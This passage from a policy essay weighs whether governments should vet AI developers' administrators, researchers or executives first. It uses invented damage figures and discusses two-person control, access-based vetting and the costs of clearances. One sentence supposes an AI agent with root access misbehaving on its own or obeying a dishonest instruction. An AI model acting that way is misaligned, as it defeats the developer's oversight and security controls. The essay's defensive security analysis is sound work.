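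That calculation assumes the administrator and the dishonest researcher act independently. If both work for the same foreign intelligence service, the administrator can switch off monitoring when the researcher needs it off. Administrators' control over the safeguards on other people is therefore a modest reason to worry about lone offenders and a much stronger reason to worry about states.

### A recruiter who can choose

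The formula treats each person's chance of betrayal as fixed. That suits someone like Schulte, who acted on a personal grievance, but a foreign intelligence service can choose whom to approach. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on espionage against AI developers, lists planting spies and "seducing, cajoling, or threatening employees" among the methods states use. A service that finds one employee too risky to recruit can approach another.

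With the same invented numbers, recruiting an unvetted administrator is worth 60 units to the service, which is the damage of 100 times the 60 percent chance that controls fail. If vetting stops 30 percent of recruited administrators, a vetted one is worth 42, which is still more than the 12 for an unvetted researcher.

Suppose the government vets 180 of the 200 administrators. A recruiter who knows which 20 it missed will approach one of them and still expect 60, so the 180 investigations achieve nothing against this recruiter. When the government vets the last 20, the most the recruiter can expect falls to 42. Nearly all the benefit comes from the final few cases, which is the main reason to prefer a group small enough to vet completely.

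Partial vetting protects more if the recruiter cannot tell who has been vetted. Picking an administrator at random when 180 of 200 have been vetted would be worth about 44, so vetting those 180 would provide most of the protection. A developer should therefore keep its list of vetted staff secret. This may be difficult, since people often mention clearances on their CVs and colleagues will know who had to fill in the forms. If a published rule covered only some job titles, a recruiter could use it to identify administrators who were not required to be vetted.

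Complete coverage also has to include cloud companies' administrators, contractors and former staff whose accounts still work. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

Two-person control also changes whom the recruiter targets, because it cuts the value of an unvetted administrator to 10, below the researcher's 12. Vetting every administrator would then make no difference to this recruiter, who would already be targeting researchers.

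Another weakness of complete coverage is that 42 is still a lot. A state that loses three recruits in ten may try again, especially if the lost recruits never learn who was really behind the approach. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and single out foreign agents as difficult to catch. Vetting everyone in the group makes recruitment harder but does not prevent it.

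### Researchers or executives first

The case for starting with researchers is strongest if the developer most fears losing its techniques, which a rival could reuse in every model it builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Obtaining the method before its inventors published it would not have given a rival a model to run, but the rival could have used it to make all its later models much more useful.

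In the example, this would raise the researcher's damage figure to 100. It would also raise the chance that controls fail, perhaps to 90 percent, because limits on outgoing data do not apply to what people remember. The benefit of investigating a researcher would then be 0.0135, 50 percent more than the benefit of investigating an administrator without two-person control.

However, loyal people whom an investigator would rightly approve can still give away a technique through careless talk. The advantage may also be brief, since some techniques stay valuable for years but others are discovered elsewhere within weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their defence mainly on compartments, which limit how many techniques any one person knows. They ask for government-cleared staff, or an equivalent check, only at the highest of their five security levels. Their work is good support for vetting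 the researchers who know the most valuable techniques, but it does not show that the government should vet researchers as a group before administrators.

Gekker and colleagues come closer to saying that researchers should be vetted first. One approach they describe would extend the clearance process to "AI researchers in sensitive roles". They do not compare these researchers with administrators or explain the choice, so they may be using "researchers" loosely to mean technical staff.

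Nobody seems to have argued in print that executives should be vetted first, but one could make a decent case for it. Executives know the company's plans, and they can order an engineer to grant access or skip a safeguard, a danger acknowledged in the nuclear-material rule. There are also few of them. Twenty senior executives at each of five developers would be 100 people, a fraction of the cases DCSA handles in a day.

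The published proposals to clear executives mostly have a different purpose, which is to let the government warn them about threats. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests clearances for selected staff at AI developers so that agencies can share classified intelligence with them. An industry expert interviewed for the paper complained that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. Nevo also wants faster clearances for key people in the industry so that they can receive such information.

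An executive who learns from a classified briefing that a foreign service is recruiting cluster engineers may approve two-person control the same week. That could prevent more harm than investigating the executive for disloyalty. But, as Mitch and colleagues point out, the executive must receive the briefing in a secure facility and can share little of it with colleagues. Agencies can avoid some of these restrictions by writing unclassified summaries that leave out how they obtained the information. There are so few executives that vetting them would barely delay other cases, so the government need not choose between vetting them and vetting administrators.

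### Vetting by access

Another policy would base the depth of vetting on each person's access rather than their job title. Under a proposal in Just Security, most staff would get a light check, and the few who could do the most harm would get the heaviest scrutiny. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would fall in between, with an added review of their foreign contacts.

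Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels that work in much the same way. Such a rule would cover people like Schulte, who lacked the title of administrator, and researchers who can copy a full set of weights without approval.

If "administrator" means anyone with privileged access, an administrators-first policy and an access-based one differ over only two groups of people. Access-based vetting adds researchers who can take the weights without special rights, and it gives lower priority to administrators who can do little on their own. At a developer where most engineers with root access can act alone, both policies would put nearly the same people first.

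The formula favours access-based vetting, because both the possible damage and the chance that controls fail depend on a person's access. But in practice this requires the developer to have accurate, current records of who can do what, which even the NSA lacked. Job titles are cruder but more stable, so a government that needs to act quickly might reasonably start with the teams that run the clusters, the keys and the monitoring, and correct the list as the developer's records improve.

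Access-based rules are weakest when the danger comes from what someone knows. Pistillo and colleagues note that official guidance can count a "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of insider access. An engineer who designed the alarms last year and has since changed teams may no longer have access to them, but still knows how to avoid setting them off. The identity system would not list that engineer among the people with access, so a manager would have to add the name to the vetting list by hand.

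### Cutting privileges before vetting anyone

A more radical alternative is to put the effort into limiting what administrators can do alone. In the example, an administrator without two-person control is expected to cause 0.03 units of damage a year. Two-person control reduces that by 0.025, nearly three times the 0.009 reduction from vetting, and nobody has to judge the administrator's character.

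Requiring a second person's approval also protects against dangers that vetting misses. An intruder with an honest engineer's password would still need that approval, and so would an AI agent with root access, whether it was following a dishonest instruction or misbehaving on its own. Nevo wants every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use, to resist both copying and changes made by one person.

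The case for cutting privileges first is strong if the controls work as designed, but the NSA's experience suggests that they may not for years. If two-person control covered only some systems and the chance of failure fell to 35 percent instead of 10, investigating an administrator would still be worth 0.00525, almost three times as much as investigating a researcher. A developer should therefore keep administrators at the top of the list until the restrictions on them are nearly complete, not just announced.

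Some specialists think employers rely too heavily on technology. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article drawing on 35 years of research, including studies by the Defense Department's PERSEREC, stresses human factors over purely technical defences. That emphasis supports training supervisors and making concerns easy to report at least as much as it supports background investigations.

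Vetting administrators and restricting what they can do draw on mostly different resources, because government investigators do the vetting and the developer's own engineers build the restrictions. In 2005, Cappelli and colleagues recommended least privilege and extra caution with administrators in the same list of practices. A developer should start on two-person control immediately and let the investigations proceed alongside it, because both will take months or years to finish. If government officials have time to press developers on only one of the two, they should choose the restrictions.

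### How experts ranked background checks

The only published expert ranking of vetting against other ways of securing AI is by Gekker and colleagues (2026). At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of 68 possible projects. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take.

Government background checks ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues list them tenth because they left out a project on security audits that was already on their list of the most important projects. Background checks missed the top ten for importance, scoring 24.2 against 35.2 for the tenth-place project.

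The importance scores exaggerate small differences of opinion. Experts rated each project from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. An expert who gave a 5 instead of a 4 added 90 points to the total. If all 14 experts rated background checks, the project would have reached the top ten had two of them given it a 5 instead of a 4. The experts also disagreed more about background checks than about the average project.

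Cost-effectiveness was the importance score divided by the effort required and by one plus the number of existing efforts, so a project scored higher if few people were already working on it. Background checks scored 0.48, while confidential computing, which the experts considered much more important, scored 0.02. These scores are a reason for somebody looking for a neglected problem to work on vetting, but not for a developer to choose background checks over confidential computing.

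Several of the people behind the ranking have declared financial interests. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI developers' security, and two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the workshop. The declared conflicts mainly concern projects such as audits, security testing and the oversight of agents, so they cast more doubt on those projects' high rankings than on the ranking of background checks. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias, but the participants still came largely through the organisers' professional networks.

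None of the experts ranked administrators against researchers, so the exercise provides no evidence about whom to vet first. They considered only whether better background checks deserve attention, and their lukewarm support is weak evidence for making vetting a national priority.

### What vetting would cost

Some good engineers will not apply for a job that requires them to disclose their debts, foreign friends and medical history, and others will leave when their employer introduces the requirement. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research and make a developer less attractive to talented people. Starting with administrators, rather than vetting all technical staff, limits this loss to one part of the company. But if only one developer vets its administrators, they can avoid the questions by moving to a competitor.

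Delay would do the most harm in an emergency. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), on bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis, found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and that clearance procedures do not suit a sudden need for many people. A developer that has just discovered an intruder would face a similar problem if it could give root access only to engineers who had already passed vetting. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if other safeguards make up for the missing checks. For example, a vetted colleague could watch the new engineer's work, though this occupies two people when the company is shortest of staff.

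The largest drawback of vetting could be the exclusion of foreign staff. Just Security cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China is trying to recruit such people, and a vetting system that treated every foreigner as a suspect would help it do so. Because these figures cover researchers, they are a stronger argument against a strict citizenship rule for research staff than against one for administrators. A citizenship rule for administrators could still remove engineers who are hard to replace, and it would not have stopped Snowden, Teixeira or Schulte, who were all American.

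Vetting also creates files that would be dangerous if stolen. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the forms record much of what a blackmailer would want to know, and describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the US government. A set of files on every administrator at the leading AI developers would be smaller but more useful to someone recruiting insiders, because it would identify the people with the most access and list their debts, affairs and relatives abroad. The government should keep these files apart from its ordinary personnel records and collect only what it needs to decide each case.

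The last drawback is false confidence in the people who pass. Bunn and Sagan (2014) warn in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that organisations should not assume background checks will solve their insider problem. Beant Singh had been a trusted bodyguard of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi for years before he helped to assassinate her in 1984. His loyalties seem to have changed only in the final months, so an investigation a year earlier would probably have cleared him.

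At an AI developer, this confidence could lead a colleague to approve a request without reading it because the engineer who sent it has passed a government investigation. In the example, vetting an administrator stops 30 percent of betrayals. That benefit would disappear if vetting also made colleagues so trusting that other controls failed 86 percent of the time instead of 60. Under two-person control, a much smaller rise, from 10 percent to a little over 14, would cancel it.
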